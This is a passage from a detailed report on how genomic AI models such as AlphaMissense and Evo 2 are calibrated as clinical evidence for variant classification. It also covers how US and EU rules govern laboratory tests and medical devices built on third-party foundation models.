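| Moderate for harm | 2 | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 | 0.773 to 0.878 |
| Supporting for harm | 1 | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 | 0.644 to 0.772 |
| None | 0 | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 | 0.291 to 0.643 |
| Supporting against harm | −1 | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 | 0.184 to 0.290 |
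| Moderate against harm | −2 | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 | 0.053 to 0.183 |
| Between moderate and strong | −3 | 0.070 or less | 8.8 or more | 0.017 to 0.052 |
| Strong against harm | −4 | Not reached | Not reached | 0.016 or less |

The current rules have no three-point level, so a laboratory today would count those scores as moderate.

AlphaMissense's developers label any score above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", but ClinGen's thresholds give no points to scores between 0.564 and 0.791. The ESM-1b developers' cut-off of −7.5 also falls in the range that gets no points. Researchers still use these defaults. *Identification and Computational Analysis of BRCA1 Variants in Mexican Women from Jalisco* (2026), for example, applies the 0.564 cut-off to variants in a breast cancer gene. Three of the missense variants it lists as pathogenic score 0.901, 0.971 and 0.973. The default cut-off gives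 all three the same label, but under the current rules ClinGen's general thresholds would give one point to the first and two points to each of the others.

The newer models are only slightly better than the older tools. AlphaMissense and VARITY had higher likelihood ratios than the four tools from 2022 in the range of scores that count as strong evidence, but few variants scored that high, so the gain is uncertain. No variant in the later ClinVar set had an ESM-1b score as low as −24, so in practice ESM-1b rarely if ever provides strong evidence.

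Different models can also give conflicting results for the same variant. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examined 3,550 variants that already had a PP3 code from other tools. AlphaMissense's own labels were consistent with that code for 80% of the variants but were benign for 12%. A laboratory that tries several tools and reports the most striking score will therefore overstate the evidence. Pejaver and colleagues recommend choosing one tool before seeing any scores and using it throughout, unless there is gene-specific guidance.

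Pejaver and colleagues suggest that moderate evidence from BP4 could be enough to classify a variant as "likely benign" with no other evidence. An AlphaMissense score below 0.1 might therefore be enough for that classification, but even a score of 0.999 can't classify a variant as pathogenic without other evidence.

### Evo 2, popEVE and AlphaGenome

Evo 2 scores a variant by comparing two stretches of DNA, one with the normal letter and one with the patient's. It gives each stretch a probability, and the score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The ACVRL1 study, *Beyond the Black Box*, compared several models on the same 39 variants, of which 28 were probably harmful and 11 probably harmless.

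| Model | AUC on the 39 variants |
|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.935 |
| CADD | 0.847 |
| REVEL | 0.828 |
| Evo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.708 |

The test included only 11 harmless variants, so the rough 95% confidence interval for Evo 2 is wide, from 0.54 to 0.88. The test also used a smaller version of the model, and results from one gene are weak evidence about others. Still, the test gives a laboratory no reason to choose Evo 2 over AlphaMissense for missense variants in this gene.

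Researchers are already using Evo 2 on patients' variants. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* (2026) uses its scores as additional evidence for variants found in Italian families. Evo 2 was trained only to predict DNA sequence and doesn't take measures of evolutionary constraint, gene-level intolerance or pathogenicity scores as inputs, although the paper describes it as combining them. Its scores may help researchers decide which variants to study first, but without calibration they have no defined point value as clinical evidence.

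popEVE addresses a different weakness. A score of 0.9 in one protein may not mean the same as 0.9 in another, which makes it hard to rank all the variants in one patient. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, combined evolutionary data with data from human populations to put every protein on a common scale. In a group of patients with severe developmental disorders, Orenbuch and colleagues identified variants in 442 genes, including 123 new candidate disease genes. They could also rank likely causes using only the child's DNA, which is useful when the parents aren't available for testing.

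The ACMG/AMP rules for classifying variants are meant for genes with an established role in disease, so a variant in one of the 123 candidate genes can't be classified as likely pathogenic, even with a high popEVE score, until other evidence links the gene to the disorder.

popEVE could be hard to calibrate for clinical use. Bergquist and colleagues excluded models that rely heavily on how common a variant is, because laboratories already count frequency under other codes. popEVE's use of population data may raise the same problem. They did try to calibrate EVE, an earlier related model, but it had no scores for about half of the harmless variants. The genes it didn't cover also had an unusual mix of harmful and harmless variants, so they didn't trust the thresholds enough to recommend them.

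AlphaGenome predicts how a variant changes gene activity. Avsec and colleagues reported that it matched or beat the best specialised models in nearly all of 26 tests of variant effects. Those tests mostly measured molecular effects, such as how much RNA a gene produces. A variant can change a gene's activity without making anyone ill, so these results don't establish how strong AlphaGenome's scores are as clinical evidence.

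| Model | What it scores | Covered by ClinGen's 2022 or 2025 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | Amino acid changes | Yes, up to strong |
| ESM-1b | Amino acid changes | Yes, though strong is rarely reachable |
| EVE | Amino acid changes | Tried but not recommended |
| popEVE | Amino acid changes | No |
| Evo 2 | DNA changes, coding or non-coding | No |
| AlphaGenome | Effects of DNA changes on gene activity | No |

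### Variants outside the coding sequence

Only 1% to 2% of human DNA codes for protein. Variants in the rest can also cause disease, for example by disrupting splicing, the process that cuts out unneeded stretches of RNA before a cell makes a protein. AlphaMissense and ESM-1b can't score these non-coding variants, which is why Evo 2 and AlphaGenome attract so much interest.

ClinGen's thresholds for missense variants don't apply to non-coding variants. Pejaver and colleagues' method could in principle calibrate a model on any type of variant, but it needs enough variants of known effect, and laboratories have classified far fewer non-coding variants outside splice sites. For splicing, ClinGen's separate 2023 guidance accepts a score of 0.2 or more from the SpliceAI tool as supporting evidence. The draft rules also treat splicing separately, and ClinGen says their calculator has its own caps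 on splicing evidence.

The Mexican study interprets one non-coding BRCA1 variant as pathogenic, and the only score in its table is 0.73 from SpliceAI. A prediction like that would support the classification but provide far fewer than the ten points needed. The rest would have to come from other evidence, such as an RNA test showing that the variant disrupts splicing.

AlphaGenome predicts thousands of measurements for each variant. If a laboratory checked 5,000 of them and flagged any change in the top 0.1% for that measurement, a typical variant would produce about five flags by chance. The laboratory would therefore have to decide in advance which tissue and measurement matter for the patient's disease, then calibrate the scores for that choice.

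GPN-Star, which was better than Evo 2 at identifying disease-causing variants, is another candidate for non-coding DNA. Its scores would still need the same conversion before a laboratory could count them as evidence.

### Circularity

A calibration is circular if the model and the labels used to check it drew on the same data. In the simplest case, the model is tested on variants it was trained on, like an imaging model tested on scans from its pretraining data. To avoid this, Pejaver and colleagues removed the variants each tool had trained on, where they could get the list.

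Bergquist and colleagues didn't do this filtering for AlphaMissense, because its developers hadn't trained it on ClinVar. But the developers did use gnomAD variants as examples of harmless ones, and many of ClinVar's harmless variants also appear in gnomAD. AlphaMissense may therefore have learned to give low scores to some of the variants it was tested on. It flagged a slightly smaller share of gnomAD variants as harmful than any other tool did (12.5%, against 13.3% for REVEL), and Bergquist and colleagues couldn't tell whether its training was the reason.

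The labels can be circular too. If a laboratory uses REVEL to help classify a variant and then submits the result to ClinVar, REVEL will look accurate when someone later tests it on that variant. This effect was probably small in the 2019 ClinVar data that both ClinGen studies used, because a prediction was worth at most one point at the time. Since 2022, predictions have been worth up to four points, so later labels are more likely to be circular, including the January 2025 labels in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*. More laboratories are also contributing labels, since ACGS says NHS laboratories in England must now submit their variants to ClinVar.

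Pejaver and colleagues suggest that laboratories record in ClinVar which tool they used, its version and the raw score. Researchers could then leave out any variant whose classification depended on the tool they were testing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying odds is valid only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Models often learn which positions in a protein matter, and laboratories may already have counted this information under another code, such as PM1, which gives two points to a variant in a critical region of the protein.

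A variant with four points from AlphaMissense under PP3 and two from PM1 would total six, enough to be classified as likely pathogenic. But both scores may reflect the same fact, that the region has changed little during evolution. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend capping PP3 and PM1 at four points combined, which would leave this variant uncertain. They warn of similar overlap between PP3 and PM5, the code for another harmful change at the same position, but their cap doesn't cover PM5. The Arg117Pro example uses both PP3 and PM5, and its total is the minimum for its class.

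Evidence from population frequency can also overlap with a model's score. Laboratories often give a point to variants that are absent from the population, and AlphaMissense's training treated variants seen in the population as harmless. Bergquist and colleagues didn't consider this a reason to exclude AlphaMissense, but its score and the frequency evidence are probably not fully independent.

Combining an Evo 2 score with another model's score carries the same risk, since both reflect evolutionary patterns. If the two agree, the second score may add little evidence.

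### Thresholds that don't fit every gene

The 2022 calibration used about six classified variants per gene on average, so its thresholds describe disease genes as a group. In some genes a moderate score may be a reliable sign of harm, while in others even a high score may not be.

BRCA1 is a good example because laboratories have studied so many of its variants. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that AlphaMissense scores of 0.75 or more multiplied the odds that a variant was harmful by about 7, which is moderate evidence, and that scores of 0.65 or less reduced the odds by a similar factor. Only 5% of variants fell between these cut-offs. Under the general thresholds, scores from 0.170 to 0.791 count as no evidence either way.

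But these BRCA1 figures are averages over a wide range of scores, so a variant scoring 0.76 counts as equally strong evidence as one scoring 0.99, although its true odds are probably lower. Pejaver and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason and calculated the odds around each score instead.

Researchers are developing ways to set thresholds for individual genes, including a free software package called *acmgscaler*. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) tests this approach on variants classified by expert panels, changing only the points for predictions and checking whether each variant's class changes. The results favour gene- and domain-specific thresholds. Most genes, however, have too few classified variants, which makes general thresholds unreliable for them and better ones hard to fit. Pooling data from similar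 regions of different proteins helps, but only if harmful variants behave alike in those regions.

### Gaps between ancestries

Mighton and colleagues report that people from under-represented ancestry groups receive more uncertain results because fewer population data and clinical studies include them. About a third of multi-gene test reports include at least one uncertain variant.

Population data help because a variant that is common in healthy people is unlikely to cause a rare, severe disease. Suppose a harmless variant makes up 0.5% of the copies of a gene in some population. If a database includes only 50 people from that population, who carry 100 copies of the gene, there is a 61% chance that none of them has the variant. The variant would then look very rare, and a laboratory might count that as evidence of harm. With 5,000 people from that population, the variant would almost certainly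 appear.

AlphaMissense's training used variants seen in gnomAD as harmless examples. Harmless variants from poorly represented populations were less likely to be included, so they could get scores that are too high. A laboratory that uses both a variant's rarity and its AlphaMissense score as evidence might then count the same missing data twice.

Models trained only on DNA or proteins from many species, such as Evo 2 and ESM-1b, should be less exposed to this because they don't use human variant frequencies. But calibration still depends on ClinVar labels, which come from the patients laboratories have tested. Both ClinGen studies set one threshold per tool for everyone. A useful check would be to take harmless variants found mainly in one population, count how many each tool flags, and repeat this for other populations.

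### How a functional assay compares

A functional assay is a laboratory experiment that measures what a variant does, for example by putting it into cells and checking whether the protein still works. Laboratories count the result as evidence under the codes PS3 and BS3. They have to validate an assay much as they would a model, by testing it on variants whose effects are known.

Under ClinGen's 2019 guidance, an assay needs at least 11 such variants to provide moderate evidence, unless there is a fuller statistical analysis. That is a low bar, because an assay that reads six harmless variants correctly could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. ClinGen's thresholds for AlphaMissense come from thousands of variants and include a margin for error, so by this measure the model has been tested more strictly.

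However, the assay's 11 variants all come from the gene in question, while a model's thousands of variants are spread over nearly 2,000 genes. An assay is also less likely to double-count evidence, because it measures the variant's effect directly. But it can still measure the wrong thing. For example, an experiment that starts from already-spliced RNA will miss a variant that disrupts splicing.

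Larger assays now get a more demanding calibration than the minimum. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (2026) calibrated each of 61 datasets from 37 genes separately, with up to eight points available for a variant. The researchers then used All of Us, a large US health study, to check whether people carrying the variants had the disease more often. This tests clinical validity better than either ClinGen study of computer models did, because those studies checked the scores only against other laboratories' classifications.

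Functional assays cover few genes, whereas a model can score almost any missense variant within seconds. Bergquist and colleagues consider the best predictions comparable to assays for some variants, which is fair when the predictions reach strong evidence. If a laboratory has both, a model would add little to an assay that had already reached the cap in ClinGen's draft *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, because functional and predictive evidence share one capped score.

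## Who regulates genomic models used by laboratories?

In both the United States and the European Union, a hospital laboratory can generally use a genomic model's score in a patient's report even if no regulator has reviewed the model. Inspectors check the laboratory, and regulators review the model mainly when a company sells it as part of a medical product.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital laboratory sequences the BRCA1 gene of a woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer, and finds a rare missense variant. Other evidence gives the variant four points under the ACMG/AMP rules. AlphaMissense scores it at 0.95, which adds two points under ClinGen's thresholds. With a total of six, the laboratory classifies the variant as "likely pathogenic", and the woman decides to have both breasts removed. Without the model's two points, the laboratory would have reported the variant as uncertain,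 and the case for surgery would have been weaker.

| Step | Who checks it in the US | Who checks it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory sequences the gene | Federal inspectors or an accreditor | An accreditor or national authority |
| Software scores the variant | The laboratory, or FDA if a company sells the software for this purpose | The laboratory, or an outside certifier if a company sells the software |
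| The score becomes points | ClinGen, whose thresholds are voluntary | The same |
| The laboratory signs the report | Its director | Its responsible specialist |
| The patient has surgery | Her doctors, who rely on the report | The same |

### What the US laboratory rules leave out

The BRCA1 test in this case is a laboratory-developed test, one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the main federal rules for such tests come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, enforces these rules.

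Under CLIA, a laboratory that tests human specimens needs certification from CMS or accreditation from a CMS-approved body. If it develops complex tests, its director must be a licensed physician or hold a relevant doctorate. Inspectors visit regularly, and the laboratory must take part in proficiency testing, in which it analyses samples from an outside organiser several times a year.

These rules should catch a laboratory that mixes up samples or misreads DNA. They don't address clinical validity, so a laboratory can comply without showing that its results are associated with disease. In the invented case, CLIA covers whether the woman has the variant, but not whether the variant causes cancer, which AlphaMissense was used to help determine.

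Proficiency testing could cover interpretation too, but it might miss an error that most laboratories share. If the organiser takes the majority answer as correct and most laboratories use AlphaMissense, they could all pass with the same wrong classification.

### The 2025 Texas ruling

The FDA had long said that laboratory-developed tests were medical devices, but it mostly chose not to enforce device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement over four years. The agency estimated that the rule would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and about 10,000 new tests a year.

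Even under that rule, the BRCA1 test might not have needed a full review. The FDA planned exceptions for existing tests with only limited changes, and for some tests that a health system makes to meet its own patients' unmet needs. Adding a new genomic model to an existing test, however, might have counted as more than a limited change.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule nationwide. The legal definition of a device lists items such as instruments, machines and implants, and he read it as covering physical products. In his view, a laboratory test is a professional service that uses such products, just as a radiologist's service uses an X-ray machine. He also reasoned that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA if FDA already had power over the same tests.

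FDA had argued that a test's reagents and instruments work together as a system, and that this system is a device regardless of who builds it. The government didn't appeal, and FDA formally withdrew the rule in September 2025. Congress has considered two bills that would settle who regulates these tests, but has passed neither. The VALID Act would create a new review route for them, while the VITAL Act would leave them under CLIA.

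The court described tests that professionals develop and perform "within a single clinical laboratory", but Papagiannopoulos points out that it didn't explain what happens when more than one organisation develops a test. This gap matters a lot for foundation models. A laboratory using AlphaMissense depends on a model that Google DeepMind trained, so a critic could argue that the test has two developers. The laboratory could reply that it has always used other companies' tools. That reply seems closer to the court's reasoning, but no court appears to have decided the point.

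### When variant software is a device

A company that sells interpretation software to laboratories is in a different position, because it sells a product. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016, but only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring instrument.
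2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental move towards deregulation.

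For genomics the policy is strict. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), genetic sequences and files listing a patient's variants count as "patterns". Software that analyses them to judge their clinical relevance therefore fails the first condition and is a device. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it gives these examples of how FDA would treat different products:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
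|---|---|
| Reads a patient's variant file and recommends approved treatments | Device |
| Takes BRCA1 status from the medical record, with family history and past mammograms, and suggests extra breast screening | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Predicts heart disease risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same, but adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Device |

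The third row reflects the main relaxation in 2026. FDA will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This doesn't help a company selling variant software, because the product must still meet the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, classifies the software in the last row as failing the first two conditions.

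So if a company sold the hospital a program that ran AlphaMissense on the woman's variant file, FDA would consider it a device. But once the laboratory's conclusion is in her medical record, other software can use her BRCA1 status as ordinary medical information. In FDA's BRCA1 example, the result doesn't have to come from an authorised test, although it does in the next example, about EGFR mutations in lung cancer. A model's score can therefore influence her later care without FDA having reviewed either the model or the software that uses the result.

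FDA gives no example of a laboratory that writes its own scoring program. After the Texas ruling, such a laboratory could argue that the program is part of its service. FDA might then regulate a calculation as a device when a company sells it, but not when a hospital does the same calculation in-house.

Papagiannopoulos suggests that software companies might also use the ruling, because the judge limited devices to physical products. That argument looks harder to win, because in 2016 Congress excluded only certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which implies that other medical software can be one.

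### New York State and the College of American Pathologists

New York State fills part of the gap by reviewing many laboratory-developed tests before patients there can have them. Its reviewers can ask for evidence of clinical validity as well as accurate measurement. A laboratory anywhere in the country also needs a state permit to test specimens from New York. FDA's 2024 rule included an exception for tests with New York's approval, so the agency evidently gave the state's review some weight. But the state approves a laboratory's test, not AlphaMissense in general, and a hospital that takes no specimens from New York doesn't need its approval.

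The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is one of the accreditors that CMS accepts. Its inspectors, many of whom work in other laboratories, use checklists that cover sequencing in more detail than CLIA does. For example, a laboratory has to validate the software that turns raw sequencing data into a list of variants. An inspector could ask the hospital in this case why it chose AlphaMissense and how it applies the score, but CAP accredits the laboratory and doesn't certify the model.

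### The European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) sorts tests into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Human genetic tests fall into class C. Software that works independently of any other device is classified by its own purpose, so a product sold to interpret BRCA1 variants would normally be class C too. The maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The maker's evidence must cover both analytical and clinical performance. Some products sold under the older rules have until the end of 2028 to comply.

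Hospital laboratories can avoid this certification. Article 5(5) exempts tests that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, on conditions that include:

- The institution doesn't make the test on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.
- It has a suitable quality management system, and its laboratory complies with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules.
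- It reviews experience from using the test and corrects problems.
- It can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The last condition doesn't apply until 31 December 2030. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* describes the product in question as CE-marked, meaning its maker has declared that it complies with EU law.

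Unlike CLIA, the regulation requires even an exempt test to meet general safety and performance requirements, which include clinical performance where relevant. A European laboratory therefore needs evidence that its BRCA1 result is associated with disease, though no notified body checks that evidence before the laboratory uses the test.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the exemption for in-house tests. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* says the proposal would remove the condition that no equivalent product is available and let laboratories rely on their ISO 15189 accreditation. A hospital could then keep its own variant-scoring software even if a certified product did the same job. It could also transfer an in-house test to another health institution when public health or patients' needs justified it, according to EHA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation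 (IVDR)*. A genomic model transferred this way could be used on a population whose ancestry differs from that of the population it was validated on.

In June, BioMed Alliance's *IH IVD Info sheet* (2026) still described these changes as proposals, and they don't appear to have become law by December 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* forecast adoption as late as the second quarter of 2027. The same package would remove AI diagnostics from the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements.

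### A sequencing test that FDA reviewed

FoundationOne CDx shows what a laboratory has to provide for premarket approval. Foundation Medicine runs the test, which looks for changes in 324 genes in tumour tissue. FDA approved it in November 2017 to help doctors choose among eighteen treatments. It is a useful comparison because Foundation Medicine had offered an earlier version as a laboratory-developed test since 2012. However, it isn't built on a foundation model, and it guides treatment choices, whereas the BRCA1 test looks for inherited risk.

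Innolitics' *FoundationOne CDx* reproduces FDA's summary of the evidence. The main studies were:

| Comparison | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another sequencing test | 188 | Found 94.6% of the small variants that the other test found |
| The earlier laboratory-developed version | 165 | Found 98.6% of the variants that the earlier version found |
| Repeated runs of the same samples | 47, of which 46 counted | Found the treatment-related variants in every valid run |
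| Approved tests for particular treatments | 175 to 406 per study | No worse than the approved tests |

The summary also shows weaknesses. The test found only 171 of the 205 small DNA insertions and deletions (83.4%) that the other sequencing test found. Its estimates of how many mutations a tumour has overall met the target for consistency between runs in only 23 of 46 samples. A laboratory-developed test could have the same weaknesses without its customers seeing such figures.

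Milbury, Creeden and colleagues (2022) reported a total of more than 30,000 test results in *Clinical and analytical validation of FoundationOne®CDx*. The number of patients was smaller because the laboratory tested some samples repeatedly. In the repeatability study, for example, it ran most samples 36 times.

For some treatments, the company also ran "bridging" studies, which retest stored samples from a drug trial to estimate whether the drug would have worked as well in patients chosen by the new test. FDA lists one for PIK3CA mutations. Bridging studies come much closer to showing clinical utility than a comparison between two laboratory tests does.

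Premarket approval still leaves much of the interpretation to the laboratory. FDA's approval of Foundation Medicine's test ties certain findings to named treatments, while the other findings are "not prescriptive or conclusive" for any specific drug. Milbury and colleagues explain that the company provides additional genomic analyses as a professional service under CLIA and CAP rules. If the company used a genomic model in those analyses, FDA's approval of the test might not cover the model.

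### Professional oversight or premarket review

Laboratories argue that qualified professionals already oversee their tests and can improve them faster than a regulator can review them. BRCA1 testing began as a laboratory service. The FDA estimated that its 2024 rule would cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades, and conceded that laboratories might raise prices or spend less on new tests. European laboratories also argue that commercial tests aren't always better than in-house ones. Cobbaert (2025) describes commercial tests that performed badly enough to harm patients, which is one reason hospitals make their own.

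Critics reply that skilled staff can't make a test useful if its result doesn't track disease. FDA argued this in the Texas case and cited inaccurate tests that may have hurt patients. Milbury and colleagues also favour premarket review. They contrast the 77,364 genetic tests in a US government registry with the only 25 non-imaging companion diagnostics (tests for choosing a treatment) on FDA's list. The comparison is loose because most genetic tests have other purposes. Many of the paper's authors work for Foundation Medicine, which would benefit if its competitors had to meet the same standard.

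The critics have the better argument about the clinical validity of genomic models. A hospital laboratory can check its sequencing thoroughly, but it sees few patients with any one rare variant. Its patients couldn't supply nearly as many variants as the thousands ClinGen used to set its thresholds.

The laboratories are right that full premarket review of every test would waste effort, because hundreds of laboratories may use the same model. An outside body could instead validate each version of a model once, and each laboratory would then only have to show that it runs that version correctly. ClinGen already does much of the scientific work, and FDA accepts that public variant databases can support a sequencing test's clinical validity. But ClinGen can't compel laboratories to use its thresholds, and after the Texas ruling, FDA would probably need a new law to require hospital laboratories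 to use a validated model.

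## Who answers for a model the device maker did not build?

A company that sells a medical device is responsible for all of it, including a foundation model that somebody else pretrained. In its discussion paper on generative devices, FDA likewise says that the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, according to Covington's summary. But the maker may not know what the training data contained, which failures the upstream developer has already seen, or when the next version will be released. Aidoc avoids this problem by pretraining its own model, but companies that download an encoder, or pay to use one on somebody else's servers, still face it.

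### Software of unknown provenance

Device makers have used other people's software in their products for decades, mostly operating systems, databases and code libraries. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls such components "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records, so a downloaded encoder usually qualifies.

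The standard dates from 2006, and its requirements for software that could contribute to an injury are much better suited to a database than to a foundation model.

| What the maker must do | For a database | For an encoder such as RETFound |
|---|---|---|
| Record its name, supplier and version | Easy | Easy for a downloaded file |
| State what hardware and software it needs | Easy | Easy |
| State the functions and performance the device needs from it | "Return exactly what the device stored" | Hard, because nobody can say what the right features are |
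| Check any list of known faults the supplier publishes (the "anomaly list") | Suppliers often publish one | There usually isn't one |
| Plan for upgrades and patches | The supplier announces them | Simple for a frozen copy, hard for a hosted model |

An encoder's interface is easy to specify. RETFound takes a photograph of a fixed size and returns lists of numbers, called features. A device maker can check the lists' length but not whether the features are right, because there is no reference standard for them. The maker can instead set targets for the whole device, such as flagging 90% of retinopathy cases. This is a good test of the product, but if the device fell short, the maker couldn't tell from the result whether the encoder or the maker's own classifier caused the failure.

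The anomaly list is a bigger problem. A database supplier can list a bug, the versions it affects and the patch that fixes it. A foundation model's faults are mostly statistical, like CheXzero's tendency to miss more disease in Black women, and there may be no patch for them. IEC 62304 also requires a maker to check only the lists that the supplier has published so, read literally, it requires no check when the supplier publishes none.

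A careful device maker could compile its own list of a model's known faults from independent research. The list for the pathology encoder Phikon-v2 would include that its features reveal which medical centre an image came from. But such research covers only the popular encoders, and a maker that has fully fine-tuned its copy can't assume that the published faults remain or that no new ones have appeared.

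### FDA guidance and supplier controls

FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, last revised in 2023, similarly calls for the device maker to explain what the software is, what it does, how the maker knows it works, and how the maker will keep track of it. The guidance goes further than IEC 62304 when a failure could cause death or serious injury, in which case the maker should also show that the software's developer used sound methods, preferably by auditing the developer. If an audit isn't possible and the remaining risk is still high, the software may be unsuitable for the device under the guidance.

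Few makers of AI devices could arrange that audit. A university group may have no formal development procedures to inspect, and a large AI company has little reason to let a small customer audit it. Applied strictly, this part of the guidance would keep many encoders out of high-risk devices. Triage and other assistive software is less affected, because a radiologist still reads the scan.

Supplier controls are the quality rules for choosing and supervising the companies that provide parts. Since February 2026, FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality-system standard for device makers. A maker has to select suppliers according to risk and verify what they deliver. Where applicable, it must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before making significant changes. These controls work for suppliers that sell sensors or software under contract.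 A maker that downloads model weights from a public website has no such agreement, and the university that posted them doesn't have to tell anyone when it finds a fault.

The rules are also written for products that change in distinct steps. Lenz points out that after release, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative product may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any identifiable change.

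FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* doesn't directly address third-party or open-source foundation models, according to lawyers at DLA Piper (2025). It does include an example of a model card, which is a short factual summary of a model, and Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reports that it recommends that submissions describe the data used for development. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, nevertheless considers foundation models in scope and would list them in the supplier-evaluation file and the software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. Listing the model is sensible, but it only records that the product contains it. The two readings are compatible, since general rules about components can cover a foundation model without explaining what to do when its training data are unknown.

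### The master file that FDA has floated

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests a way for reviewers to get the missing information without making it public. An upstream developer could voluntarily submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File". Hall Render gives the fullest account of how it might work:

1. The upstream developer sends FDA confidential information about the model. This could include its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failure modes, results for patient subgroups, and commitments about updates.
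2. A device maker that uses the model asks the developer for permission to refer to the file.
3. The maker cites the file in its own submission, and FDA's reviewers can read it alongside the maker's test results.
4. The maker still doesn't see the contents, unless the developer chooses to share them.

The idea extends FDA's existing programme of device master files, which the agency created to protect suppliers' trade secrets while still allowing a proper scientific review. FDA suggests using them when several products share a material or process, such as a sterilisation method. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the proposal to the version for drugs, which lets a gel capsule manufacturer tell FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company.

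A capsule does much the same job in every drug, so one file can cover most questions about it, but an encoder's effect depends on the task, the classifier built on it and the patients. A file on RETFound might describe its training photographs in detail without showing that any retinopathy product built on it works. This is a good reason for the arrangement Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, in which the file would authorise nothing by itself and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

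Confidentiality also limits how much the file would help the maker. Suppose the file shows that very few pretraining images came from patients under 40. A reviewer might ask the maker for more test cases in that age group, but the maker couldn't have used the information earlier, when listing hazards and designing its study. A public model card would help more because the maker could read it at that stage.

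The paper covers generative devices, so it's unclear whether the new type of file would be available for an image-only encoder in a product that flags disease. The existing programme may already be open to such models. Innolitics reports that FDA, in its minutes of a 2024 meeting, suggested a master file for a foundation model used as a component of another company's device.

### Who would bother to file?

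FDA acknowledges in its paper that upstream developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics) and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The developer prepares the file and risks revealing something valuable, while the device maker gets the clearance. A general AI company may earn very little from medical devices. A university group might be happy to share the information but have nobody to maintain the file after its grant ends.

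Even the existence of a file could be sensitive. LexBlog discusses similar master files for AI models used in drug development, and advises prospective holders that some information about these files is public.

Innolitics argues that filing a master file could become a selling point, because it would help customers get their devices through review. That is most plausible for companies that mainly license medical models, but their customers can already require information by contract. While filing is voluntary, developers are least likely to file for the models where a master file is most needed, such as general-purpose models about which they disclose little.

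The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a strong argument against holding doctors responsible for hidden faults. It helps less in dividing responsibility between two technology companies, since the upstream developer knows the training data and the device maker knows the patients and the purpose.

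Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the device maker's own model. A device maker can track its product's results, but it would need the foundation model developer's cooperation to find out why they change.

### Downloaded, hosted or licensed

How much control a maker has depends largely on how it gets the model.

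| | Weights downloaded and frozen | Model on a vendor's servers | Model licensed from a medical supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it? | The maker, as often as it likes | The maker can test the outputs, but only the vendor can inspect the weights | The maker, with the supplier's own results if the contract includes them |
| Who can freeze it? | The maker | The vendor | The maker, if it holds a copy or the contract fixes the version |
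| Who can trace a fault? | The maker can identify the exact file, but often not the training data behind the fault | Mainly the vendor | The supplier, and the maker if it has audit rights |

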